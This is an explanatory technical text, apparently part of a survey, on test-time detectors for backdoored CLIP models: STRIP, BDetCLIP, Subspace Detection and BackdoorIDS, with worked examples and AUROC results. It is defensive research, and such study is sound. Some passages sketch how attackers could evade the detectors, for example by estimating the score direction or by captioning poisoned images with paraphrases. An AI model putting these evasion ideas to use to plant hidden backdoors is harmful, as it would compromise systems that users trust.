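Niu and colleagues do not explain why triggered images have higher entropy, so the explanation here is an inference. STRIP's formula averages the entropy of each copy's prediction and ignores whether the copies agree. Suppose CLIP labels three overlaid copies of a clean dog photo "car", "cup" and "tent", each with a probability of 95% and the remaining 5% on one other class. Each copy has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, the same as if CLIP had labelled all three "banana" with that confidence. CLIP's softmax turns small leads in similarity into high confidence, so clean images may well get low entropies even when their copies disagree.

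A blended trigger is faint and covers the whole picture, so an overlay disturbs all of it. What remains of the trigger may be too weak to move the embedding to the target class but strong enough to move it away from the objects in the picture. The embedding is then not close to any one class, and the probability spreads out, which raises the entropy. An even split over eight classes, for example, has an entropy of 3 bits. A patch trigger has strong contrast in one spot and may survive some overlays but not others, which would leave its AUROC closer to 0.5.

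Some results on ordinary classifiers fit this account. Liu and colleagues tested STRIP on a trigger that a network generates separately for each image, so blending in another image should spoil it. STRIP's AUROC was between 0.249 and 0.430 in nine of ten classifiers. But faintness alone can't be the cause, because STRIP caught the faint Hello Kitty trigger, and its AUROC for blended triggers in Liu and colleagues' classifiers ranged from 0.533 to 0.959.

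The poisoning rate might account for the difference, since a model that encounters a trigger less often in training may recognise it less reliably once it is damaged. Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data. For the fine-tuned CLIP models, the rate was 0.3%, and STRIP reversed for most blended triggers. For the model trained from scratch, it was about 0.05%, and STRIP reversed for patches as well. But these models also differ in their training data and in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoning rate. Backdooring the same CLIP model at several rates and counting how many overlaid copies are still assigned to the target class would test the explanation directly.

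## Comparing descriptive prompts with irrelevant ones

A CLIP user can also detect triggered images by keeping the image fixed, changing the text, and measuring how their similarity changes. BDetCLIP, which had the highest average AUROC in the comparison above, works this way. Niu and colleagues based it on the observation that, in a backdoored model, changing a class's text from a good description to a partly irrelevant one clearly lowers its similarity to a clean image but changes its similarity to a triggered image much less.

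They suggest this is because a trigger is usually a simple pixel pattern with no meaning of its own. Training links the pattern to the target class, but not to fur, fins or anything else a description of an object might mention. A dog photo contains fur and ears, so it matches a sentence about them better than a sentence about city traffic.

### Writing the prompts

Before deployment, a language model writes two kinds of text for each class. Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 in their main experiments.

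The descriptive sentences cover attributes that help to identify the class. The instruction to GPT-4 uses goldfish as a worked example, with sentences about colour, body shape, fins, scales and swimming behaviour. It also rules out uninformative statements, such as saying that goldfish are living things.

For the irrelevant prompt, GPT-4 writes one random sentence of at most ten words, unrelated to the class. For goldfish it wrote "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." The defender puts this sentence after the ordinary prompt, "A photo of a goldfish," so the irrelevant prompt still names the class.

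### The score

For each class $y$, the detector averages the embeddings of the descriptive sentences to get $\bar d_y$ and embeds the irrelevant prompt to get $r_y$. It then compares both with the image's embedding $v(x)$ and adds up the differences over all classes:

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{y}\Big[\cos\big(v(x), \bar d_y\big) - \cos\big(v(x), r_y\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers every class because the defender doesn't know which class the image belongs to. The detector flags the image if $\Omega(x)$ is below a threshold, which the defender chooses using clean images.

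In this invented example, the clean image is a dog photo and the triggered copy has "banana" as its target.

| Class | Clean: descriptions | Clean: irrelevant prompt | Clean: difference | Triggered: descriptions | Triggered: irrelevant prompt | Triggered: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| cat | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| banana | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
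| **Total** | | | **0.13** | | | **0.04** |

The triggered copy is most similar to the two "banana" texts, as the attacker intended, but its similarity barely changes between them. With a threshold of 0.08, the detector would flag the triggered copy and accept the clean photo.

### The score as a single dot product

Niu and colleagues do not present it this way, but the formula simplifies if the prompts are fixed. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product once both have length 1. Scale $v(x)$, $\bar d_y$ and $r_y$ to length 1 and mark the scaled versions with hats. Then

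$$\Omega(x) = \sum_y \big(\hat v(x)\cdot \hat d_y - \hat v(x)\cdot \hat r_y\big) = \hat v(x)\cdot w, \qquad w = \sum_y \big(\hat d_y - \hat r_y\big)$$

The vector $w$ doesn't depend on the image, so the defender can compute it once and store it. Testing an image then adds only a dot product between $w$ and the image's embedding, which classification already computes. An embedding has 1,024 numbers in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 512 in ViT-B/32, so the extra work is negligible, however many classes or descriptions there are. STRIP and TeCo need dozens of extra encoder runs per image.

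Up to a constant factor, $w$ is the average embedding of the descriptions minus the average embedding of the irrelevant prompts. An image's score is its dot product with $w$, so it measures the image's position along the line through these two averages.

With many classes, an image's own class hardly affects that position. In the three-class example, "dog" contributes 0.08 of the clean photo's total of 0.13. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet-1K, and that each of the other 999 contributes 0.02. The total is then 20.06, and "dog" contributes 0.4% of it. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from the photo's similarity to texts about other things, and very little comes from the intuitive explanation, that a dog photo matches text about dogs less well once the text turns to traffic.

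Whether the detector works depends on where the triggered images lie along $w$. They tend to lie close together and close to the target class's text, so their scores should be similar. Suppose most clean images score between 10 and 25. The detector catches nearly all the triggered images if they cluster around 5, but misses nearly all of them if another target class puts the cluster around 15. This can happen even if the trigger has moved their embeddings just as far, because movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

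Clean images have the same problem. If photos of some class score low along $w$, the detector will regularly flag them. A user with clean photos of each class can check for this in advance by comparing the average scores. Classes with high averages may be better targets for an attacker, because triggered images that land near their clean photos would also score high.

A score this simple is probably easy to evade deliberately. An attacker who can estimate $w$ could search for a trigger that keeps the dot product high while still producing the target class. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their findings to evade the detector and leave tests of such attacks to future work.

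### Results on ordinary triggers

Niu and colleagues tested BDetCLIP on the same backdoored models as the other detectors. For the fine-tuned models, the poisoned captions used the "a photo of" template. The test sets had 50,000 images for ImageNet-1K, 25,250 for Food-101 and 2,465 for Caltech-101. The table gives BDetCLIP's AUROC.

| Model and test images | Target | Patch | Blended | Label-consistent patch | Label-consistent blended | Average |
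|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ant | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.964 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | banana | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | basketball | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-1K | ant | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.903 | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | baklava | 0.941 | 0.977 | – | – | 0.959 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | dalmatian | 0.977 | 0.989 | – | – | 0.983 |

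On the model trained from scratch on CC3M, with "banana" as the target, the AUROC was 0.928 for a patch, 0.966 for a blended trigger and 0.896 for a label-consistent attack, an average of 0.930.

The results cover 23 combinations of model, target and attack. BDetCLIP did better than STRIP and SCALE-UP in all of them, and better than TeCo in 19. TeCo did better in the other four, all with blended triggers, and its largest lead was an AUROC of 0.981 to 0.942. BDetCLIP's main advantage over TeCo is consistency, since its lowest AUROC was 0.896 and TeCo's was 0.637.

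The difference was largest for invisible noise that varies from image to image. BDetCLIP had an AUROC of 0.927 against this trigger, and none of the other three methods did clearly better than chance. This is possibly because the noise pattern varies but always moves the embedding toward "banana". The other methods depend on the trigger surviving damage to the image in a particular way, while BDetCLIP uses only the embedding of the undamaged image. BDetCLIP does much worse against one trigger that attackers optimised specifically for CLIP.

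On ImageNetV2, BDetCLIP's AUROC was 0.930 for patch triggers and 0.932 for blended triggers, the same as for "banana" on ImageNet-1K. These figures add little, as do the other detectors' results on ImageNetV2.

The choice of target class made some difference. For patch triggers on ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.990 for "ant" and 0.930 for "banana", so the detector ranked the images wrongly in 1% and 7% of pairs, respectively. We would expect scores to vary by target because of the dot product, although each backdoored model also has its own encoders and therefore its own $w$. For blended triggers aimed at "banana", the AUROC was 0.932 in the ordinary attack and 0.991 in the label-consistent one, so how the attacker plants the backdoor may also matter. Niu and colleagues tried three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as targets, and backdoors aimed at some of the others could be considerably harder to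 detect.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can also have a high false positive rate. Suppose every triggered image had the same score. The AUROC would then be the share of clean images that score higher, so 7% of clean images would score lower. Any threshold that caught the triggered images would also flag that 7%, and any stricter threshold would catch no triggered images. The scores of real triggered images vary, so a stricter threshold would still catch some of them, but Niu and colleagues report only the AUROC, which isn't enough to work out how many.

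### How much triggered images depend on the text

Niu and colleagues describe triggered images as insensitive to changes in the text. They also classified images with descriptive prompts and with irrelevant ones, and the results only partly fit that description.

The backdoored models correctly classified about 54% of clean ImageNet images with the ordinary "a photo of" prompts, 47% to 48% with the descriptive sentences, and 27% to 31% with the irrelevant prompts. If changing the prompts did not affect how the models classified triggered images, the attack success rate should have stayed near its original 97% or more.

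The attack success rate stayed fairly high for some models. With "ant" as the target and an ordinary patch attack, it fell from 98.3% with ordinary prompts to 82.1% with descriptions and 84.0% with irrelevant prompts. In the label-consistent version of the same attack, it fell from 97.1% to 75.2% with descriptions and 11.6% with irrelevant prompts. The irrelevant prompts removed almost nine-tenths of that attack's successes, but less than half of the model's correct answers on clean images. For a label-consistent patch attack with "banana" as the target, descriptions lowered the success rate from 97.4% to 0.4%.

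BDetCLIP still detected the triggers in these two models well, with an AUROC of 0.979 for "ant" and 0.931 for "banana". The two sets of results are compatible because an attack fails as soon as another class's text becomes slightly more similar to the image than the target's text is, whereas $\Omega$ adds up small differences over 1,000 classes. Good detection therefore doesn't confirm the explanation for it, since the link between trigger and target can be very sensitive to wording while the sum barely changes. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* relies on that sensitivity to detect triggered images.

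Descriptive sentences alone are not a reliable defence, although Niu and colleagues suggest that better prompts might weaken backdoors directly. With descriptive prompts, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time in the "banana" case, but the other attacks they report still succeeded between 75% and 96% of the time. Clean accuracy also fell by about six percentage points.

### How the wording affects detection

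Using ImageNet-1K with "ant" as the target, Niu and colleagues tested whether the detector needs both kinds of text by replacing one kind at a time with the plain prompt "a photo of a [class]".

| Prompts | Patch | Blended | Label-consistent patch | Label-consistent blended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, as in the main results | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.964 |
| Plain prompt instead of descriptions | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.928 |
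| Plain prompt instead of irrelevant prompt | 0.979 | 0.830 | 0.953 | 0.684 | 0.862 |
| 1 description per class | 0.988 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| 3 descriptions per class | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| 5 descriptions per class | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Irrelevant text up to 10 words | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Irrelevant text up to 20 words | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
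| Irrelevant text up to 30 words | 0.980 | 0.644 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.862 |

The irrelevant sentence matters more than the descriptions. Without it, the average AUROC falls to 0.862, mostly because the AUROC for label-consistent blended triggers drops to 0.684. Niu and colleagues explain that a clean image matches the description and the plain prompt about equally well, so its score drops toward those of triggered images. Without the descriptions, the average is still 0.928, so a user who wants simpler preparation could write one random sentence per class and no descriptions.

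Going from one description per class to five raises the average AUROC only from 0.950 to 0.964. Most of the gain is on ordinary blended triggers, which rise from 0.887 to 0.928. The main results have the same average as the test with five descriptions but differ from it by about 0.015 on each kind of blended attack, so differences of that size between rows may not mean much.

Longer irrelevant text makes detection worse. The average falls from 0.950 at up to 10 words to 0.862 at up to 30. (The 10-word figures nearly match those for one description per class, so Niu and colleagues probably used a single description in these tests.) The drop fits poorly with the idea that triggered images are insensitive to the text, because longer irrelevant text should then lower the similarity of clean images further and make the two groups easier to separate. Niu and colleagues argue that long random text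 destroys so much of the prompt's meaning that triggered images respond to it too, which raises their scores toward those of clean images.

Each change of wording changes the direction of $w$, which moves the dot products of triggered images up or down relative to those of clean ones. The position of patched images is stable, with an AUROC of at least 0.931 in every row for the ordinary patch, but the AUROC for the ordinary blended trigger ranges from 0.644 to 0.943. A defender doesn't know the trigger or the target, so they can't tailor the wording to either. Ten words is a reasonable default, but it is supported only by attacks on one target class.

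The test set-up could also have favoured the detector. Each irrelevant prompt begins with the same template that Niu and colleagues used for the poisoned captions. Training pulls triggered images toward text of that form, so they might score low just because the formula subtracts their similarity to these prompts. The test without descriptions suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. In that test, the formula *adds* the similarity to the plain template, so triggered images should score high if resemblance to the template were all that mattered. The detector still reached 0.928. Backdoors planted with varied captions, like those Carlini and Terzis described, would make a better test.

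### What a user needs

Writing the prompts is cheap, and the user has to do it only once for each list of classes. For the 101 classes of Food-101, Niu and colleagues report these costs:

| Language model | Descriptions | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 min 19 s, $2.38 | 2 min 5 s, $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 5 min 33 s, $0.42 | 1 min 24 s, $0.06 |
| Llama3-8B | 24 min 20 s | 4 min 6 s |
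| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 21 min 14 s | 4 min 16 s |

At the same rate, 1,000 classes would cost about $25 with GPT-4 and $5 with GPT-4o.

Llama and Mistral are small models that a user can download and run. Llama's prompts gave an AUROC of 0.947 for patch triggers and 0.983 for blended ones, and Mistral's gave 0.983 and 0.963. This test was presumably also on Food-101, where GPT-4's prompts gave 0.941 and 0.977. The method therefore doesn't seem to need an especially capable language model, and a user can prepare it without sending the class list to an outside company.

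The user needs a list of classes. A system that sorts product photos has one, but an image search engine that accepts any query does not. Because the score requires only two sets of texts, the search engine's user could try a general list, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, though Niu and colleagues did not test this. Very short lists could also be a problem. If the user deletes "dog" from the three-class example, the clean photo's total falls from 0.13 to 0.05 and the triggered copy's from 0.04 to 0.03, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02. The shortest lists that Niu and colleagues tested had about 100 classes. Whenever the list changes, the user has to recompute $w$ and reset the threshold.

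The user also needs text embeddings from the same model as the image embeddings. A service that returns both is enough, and the user doesn't need the weights or any examples of triggers. But if a supplier provides only the image encoder, as may happen when it is part of a larger system, the user can't compute the score, because text embeddings from another model would not lie in the same space.

Finally, the backdoor has to change the image's embedding. It barely does so in the attacks on tuned prompts that Jindal and colleagues studied, so with a fixed $w$ a triggered image would get almost the same score as its clean original. In some prompt-tuned models, a small network also adjusts the prompts to each image, so the defender can't precompute $w$ and has to embed the adjusted prompts each time. Niu and colleagues adapted their irrelevant prompts to one attack on prompt-tuned models and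 detected it well, but their adaptation requires access to the tuned prompts as well as the two encoders.

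## Rewording the predicted caption

BDetCLIP compares an image with texts about every class. A detector can instead reword only the caption the model predicted and check whether the image still matches. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose such a detector, Subspace Detection, in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*.

Song and colleagues claim that a clean photo of a banana lies close to "a photo of a banana" and to rewordings of that caption, while a triggered image lies close to the target caption but not to its rewordings. They call the first pattern deep matching and the second shallow matching. On their account, the backdoor adds a shortcut from the trigger to the target text and leaves what the encoder had already learned about images and language mostly unchanged, so the shortcut doesn't extend to other texts with the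 same meaning.

The defender doesn't have to know the target caption, because the model predicts that caption if the trigger works. The steps and figures below come from a third-party summary of the paper on the website PaperNotes.

### One rewording at a time

Song and colleagues reword the caption by paraphrasing it, translating it into other languages, or changing its font. A text encoder's input contains characters but not their fonts, so changing the font presumably means replacing ordinary letters with styled Unicode characters, such as the bold or script alphabets meant for mathematics.

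The Euclidean (straight-line) distance was measured from each image's embedding to those of its predicted caption and rewordings of that caption. For embeddings of length 1, a short distance means a high cosine similarity. Some triggered images were closer to their predicted caption than clean images were to theirs. The triggered images were much further from the reworded captions, while the clean images stayed close to theirs.

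The simplest detector of this kind rewords the predicted caption once and flags images that are far from the reworded caption. On ImageNet-1K, the average AUROC was 0.686 with a paraphrase, 0.600 with a font change and 0.589 with a translation. All three are better than chance, but none is good enough to use, and a rewording that exposes one attack can fail on another.

Rewording can also go wrong for particular classes. If a language model paraphrases "a photo of a crane" as "a picture of a tall lifting machine", a clean photo of the bird will be far from the new text. A single bad rewording would cause false alarms for the whole class.

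### From separate rewordings to a region

Subspace Detection combines many rewordings:

1. Classify the image and take the embedding of the predicted caption, $z_0$.
2. Collect several paraphrases, translations and font changes of that caption, and embed them as well.
3. Fit a low-dimensional subspace to all these text embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The detector keeps the first $K$ directions. In two dimensions with $K = 1$, the subspace is a line through the middle of the points.
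4. For each variant, take the direction from $z_0$ to the variant and sample new points further along it. Discard any point whose cosine similarity to $z_0$ differs too much from that of the original variants, presumably so that the remaining points still represent the same concept.
5. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the new points, which describes them as a cloud with a centre and a spread. Repeat the modelling three times and combine the clouds.
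6. Draw $n$ points $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}$ from the combined distribution and average their distances to the image's embedding $v(x)$:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert v(x) - z^{(i)} \big\rVert$$

The detector flags the image if $D(x)$ reaches a threshold, which the user sets with a small clean reference set.

PCA restricts the sampled points to the directions in which the rewordings vary most. A text embedding in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 1,024 dimensions, but a few dozen rewordings of one caption differ along far fewer directions. Most random points in the full space would not correspond to any sensible text.

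### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the model assigns both a clean photo of a banana and a dog photo with the trigger to "banana". The coordinates are invented, and the embeddings don't have length 1.

The predicted caption is at (0, 0), a paraphrase at (2, 0.5), a font change at (3, −1) and a translation at (4, 0.5). The points vary most along the horizontal axis, so PCA with $K = 1$ picks that axis, which accounts for about 85% of their variation. On that axis, the three variants are at 2, 3 and 4.

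Next, the detector moves further from the caption. If it goes 1.5 times as far, the new points are (3, 0), (4.5, 0) and (6, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses these three points without the similarity check or random sampling.

The clean photo is at (3, 4) and the triggered one is at (0, 4). Both are well away from the line because even a correct image-text pair is some distance apart in CLIP. The correct match in the first section's example had a similarity of only 0.27.

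| Average distance to | Clean photo | Triggered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted caption | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Variants on the line | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| Points beyond the variants | 4.42 | 6.08 |
| Points on the opposite side of the caption | 8.52 | 6.08 |

The triggered photo is closer to the predicted caption, so that distance alone would make the clean photo look more suspicious. Using the variants puts the two images in the right order, with a gap of about 1.0. Moving beyond the variants widens the gap to about 1.7, and a threshold of 5 then separates the images easily. Sampling in the opposite direction, at (−3, 0), (−4.5, 0) and (−6, 0), puts them in the wrong order again.

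### What the score measures

The formula has a simple approximation. If the detector averaged squared distances, the result would be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert v(x) - z^{(i)} \big\rVert^2 = \big\lVert v(x) - \mu \big\rVert^2 + s$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the sampled points and $s$ is their average squared distance from $\mu$. Since $s$ doesn't depend on the image, only the distance to $\mu$ affects the ranking among images with the same predicted caption. Subspace Detection averages unsquared distances, which should give almost the same ranking if the sampled points are much closer to each other than to the image.

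A user with a fixed list of classes could therefore compute one centre per class in advance and test each image with a single distance calculation. This shortcut would avoid most of the computation for repeated modelling and sampling, which PaperNotes lists as a limitation. The user should first check on some images that the shortcut gives the same ranking as the full method.

The approximation also shows how the score differs from that of BDetCLIP, which measures every image along the same direction regardless of the predicted class, while Subspace Detection has a separate centre for each class.

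However, $D(x)$ doesn't account for how far the image is from the original caption. A clean image that matches its caption poorly will also be far from the rewordings, so unusual pictures may get high scores. So may clean images that the model misclassifies, unless the wrong class is closely related to the right one. Niu and colleagues' backdoored models misclassified nearly half of clean ImageNet images, though many of these errors are presumably between similar classes. Subtracting the distance to the original caption might reduce these false alarms, but it would also add another source of noise.

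### Results on seven attacks

Song and colleagues backdoored an open-source CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M. They tested it on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

Five of their seven attacks are a standard patch (BadNets), a blended trigger, a slight image warp (WaNet), a faint striped pattern over the whole image (SIG) and the attack of Carlini and Terzis. The other two are TrojVQA, from research on systems that answer questions about images, and the optimised trigger that Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *BadCLIP*. The table gives the average AUROC over all seven.

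| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.456 | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.577 | 0.543 | 0.427 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.686 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| Font change only | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Translation only | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.543 |
| Subspace Detection | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.873 |

Subspace Detection is far better than the others on all three datasets. Its AUROC is lower on renditions and drawings. This fits the point about unusual images, since a cartoon of a dog may match every text about dogs less closely than a photograph does.

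PaperNotes also gives F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of flagged images that are triggered. On ImageNet-1K, Subspace Detection has an F1 of 0.913, and the other five detectors have between 0.668 and 0.697. If half the test images were triggered, a detector that flagged every image would get 0.667, barely below the other five detectors' scores. With the same mix, an F1 of 0.913 could mean catching 90% of triggered images while wrongly flagging about 7% of clean ones.

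The reported comparison omits TeCo and BDetCLIP, the two strongest detectors in Niu and colleagues' experiments, so Subspace Detection's large lead is over weaker detectors. PaperNotes discusses BDetCLIP only as related work. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, BDetCLIP averaged between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the target class, over four attacks that used only patch and blended triggers. Subspace Detection's 0.922 covers a more varied set of attacks on different backdoored models. We can't tell from these figures which detector is better, so it's worth trying both if a backdoored test model is available.

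AUROC also varies by attack. On ImageNet-1K, it was 0.994 for Carlini and Terzis's attack, and the summary lists 0.962 for BadNets and 0.931 for WaNet, apparently on the same dataset. If so, the other four attacks must average about 0.89, since the overall average is 0.922. PaperNotes lists SIG as one of the weaker cases.

### Which parts of the method matter

Song and colleagues also changed parts of the detector to find out how much each contributes.

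| Version | BadNets | WaNet | Carlini and Terzis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.962 | 0.931 | 0.994 |
| Font changes and paraphrases only | 0.953 | 0.913 | – |
| Worst single kind of rewording | 0.749 | 0.543 | – |
| Sampling in the opposite direction | 0.525 | 0.246 | 0.702 |

Reversing the sampling direction has the largest effect. Using two kinds of rewording instead of the worst single kind raises the AUROC by 0.20 for BadNets and 0.37 for WaNet. Adding translations as well raises it by less than 0.02 for either attack, so a user without a good translator loses little by leaving them out. Repeating the modelling more than twice also brings little improvement.

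The collapse in the last row shows that the detector has to sample on the same side of the caption as the variants. PaperNotes takes it as proof that moving beyond the variants is the core of the method, but to show that moving beyond them helps, Song and colleagues would have to compare the full method with one that samples around the variants themselves. In the two-dimensional example, the variants alone already put the images in the right order.

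The last row also suggests that triggered images do not always stay close to the exact caption. If they were at least as close to it as clean images are, but further from the variants, sampling on the opposite side should make them score lower than clean images. This happens with WaNet, where the AUROC of 0.246 means that clean images usually get the higher score. With Carlini and Terzis's attack, triggered images tend to get the higher score on both sides, which suggests that they are further from the caption itself. These images may be easy to detect because they match all "banana" texts loosely, though still better than they match texts about other classes.

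### Are triggered images sensitive to the text?

Niu and colleagues describe triggered images as insensitive to changes in the class texts, whereas Song and colleagues detect them by their sensitivity to rewording. They can both be right because they measure different things.

BDetCLIP adds up the changes in similarity over all classes. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the clean dog photo scored 20.06, nearly all of it from classes other than its own. Suppose that for a triggered image each of the 999 other classes contributes only 0.01, or 9.99 in all. Suppose also that changing the target's text strongly affects the image's similarity to it, which is 0.25 for the irrelevant "banana" prompt but only 0.18 for the descriptions of bananas. The target then contributes −0.07, and the total is 9.92. This effect barely changes BDetCLIP's total, but Subspace Detection uses only the predicted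 caption, where the effect is large.

BDetCLIP's irrelevant prompt keeps "a photo of a banana" and adds an unrelated sentence, while a translation or font change replaces the word "banana" but keeps the meaning. If the backdoor links the trigger mainly to the word, a triggered image's similarity to the text should change little when the sentence is added and a lot when the word is replaced, even within the target class.

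The reaction to rewording also varies between backdoors. In Niu and colleagues' classification tests, descriptive prompts almost eliminated one attack aimed at "banana", as expected if the matching is shallow, but a patch attack aimed at "ant" still mostly succeeded. The triggered images in the second attack may also have been far from the descriptions of ants, but closer to them than to the descriptions of other classes. Subspace Detection uses the distance itself rather than which class is closest.

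### When the attacker varies the captions

Most attackers teach the model several captions that name the target class, rather than one exact sentence. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on finding poisoned pairs in training data, assumes the attacker inserts the target class into several template sentences. According to *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), attackers can search for existing captions that contain the target word or fill in the 80 prompt templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for CLIP.

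These captions differ in wording but usually share the target word. This again suggests that the shortcut links the trigger to that word more than to any one caption. If so, "a picture showing a banana" would be a poor test because it keeps the target word, and "a long yellow fruit that you peel" would be a better one. Comparing paraphrases that keep the class name with paraphrases that drop it would settle the question and show users which kind to write.

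An attacker who knows about the detector could go further and caption the poisoned images with paraphrases and translations of the target. Training would then pull triggered images toward the whole region that the detector samples. PaperNotes acknowledges that such an attack could weaken the signal, and its appendix examines adaptive attacks. The change is easy to make because it affects only the captions, although styled letters or an unexpected mix of languages might stand out to someone inspecting the data.

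### Using the detector

The user needs image and text embeddings from the suspect model, a small clean reference set, and a source of rewordings. Song and colleagues used GPT-4 or translation software, so the quality of the rewordings depends on these tools. If the class list is fixed, the user can prepare the rewordings once and check them for mistakes such as the crane.

Because the score uses only one caption, it might also suit an image search engine, which has no class list. The engine could treat the user's query as the predicted caption and flag images that match the query but not its paraphrases. It would have to generate paraphrases for each new query, which would slow the search.

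Subspace Detection might also catch some of the backdoors that Jindal and colleagues studied, which are in tuned prompts and barely change a triggered image's embedding. If the user writes the caption variants as ordinary text, without the tuned prompts, a triggered dog photo that the model assigns to "banana" should be far from all the "banana" variants. Clean images that the tuned prompts misclassify should also be far from the variants of their predicted captions, so the user would have to measure the false positive rate on the tuned model.

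## Masking the image step by step and watching its embedding

The detectors in the last two sections compare an image with text, so they don't help a user who has only the image encoder. BackdoorIDS, by Huang, Li and colleagues, needs just that encoder and the image under test. It masks more and more of the image, encodes each version, and checks whether the embedding changes gradually or in a sudden jump. The paper is a preprint from March 2026. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, tests BackdoorIDS again and still cites it as a preprint.

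### Why the embedding jumps

In a backdoored encoder, the trigger largely determines the embedding of a triggered image. If the image shows a dog on grass, masking part of the dog or the grass therefore changes the embedding very little. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working, and the embedding jumps from the target class to a position that reflects whatever is still visible of the dog. The embedding of a clean photo changes gradually instead, because each masked piece removes only a little information.

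Huang, Li and colleagues also visualised which parts of an image the encoder relies on. At first it relied mostly on the trigger, but once the trigger stopped working, it quickly shifted to the rest of the image. They therefore call the two stages attention hijacking and attention restoration.

PatchProcessing also removes random pieces of the image, but it counts changes in the predicted label, so it needs a list of classes. BackdoorIDS uses the embedding directly, so it is suitable for image search engines and other systems without fixed classes.

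### From masked copies to a verdict

1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 tiles. Mask them one after another in random order, and encode the image at each step.
2. Keep the first three quarters of the sequence, or about 192 embeddings. Beyond that point so little of the image remains that the embeddings of clean images also change abruptly.
3. Compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every two of the first five embeddings, $e_1, \dots, e_5$, and average the ten results.
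4. Multiply this average by a scale factor $s$ to get a radius:

$$\varepsilon = s \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{1 \le i < j \le 5}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

5. Group all the embeddings with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, using the radius $\varepsilon$. Flag the image if they form more than one cluster.

DBSCAN finds clusters without being given their number in advance. A point is a core point if it has at least a minimum number of points (five here, counting itself) within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and so does any other point within the radius of one of them. The remaining points are noise. A cluster can therefore be a long chain whose ends are far apart, as long as no step along it is longer than the radius. The embeddings of a clean image usually form one such chain, while those of a triggered image contain a jump that breaks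 the chain.

The radius adapts to each image. Five tiles are only 2% of the image, so the first few masks usually miss a small trigger and leave most of a larger one visible. The first five embeddings of a triggered image are then almost identical, so the radius is tiny. The first five embeddings of a clean image are further apart, so its radius is larger.

Huang, Li and colleagues chose the scale factors by experiment, using 5 for the small encoders ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and 50 for CLIP. They explain that with encoders trained on very large datasets, the first few masks change the embedding less even for clean images, so the average distance needs a larger factor. In practice, a user with an unfamiliar encoder would still need some clean images to check the factor.

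### A clean and a triggered sequence

This example shortens the sequence to 12 embeddings and uses a scale factor of 5. Each number is an invented cosine distance from the first embedding. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the embeddings lie along a line, so the distance between any two is the difference between their numbers.

| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
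| Clean photo | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Triggered photo | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.530 |

For the clean photo, the average distance among the first five embeddings is 0.04, so the radius is 0.20. The largest later step is 0.07. All 12 embeddings form one cluster, and the detector accepts the photo.

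For the triggered photo, the average is 0.004 and the radius is 0.02. The first seven embeddings form one cluster. The next mask disables the trigger, and the embedding jumps by 0.487, about 24 times the radius. The last five embeddings form a second cluster, so the detector flags the photo.

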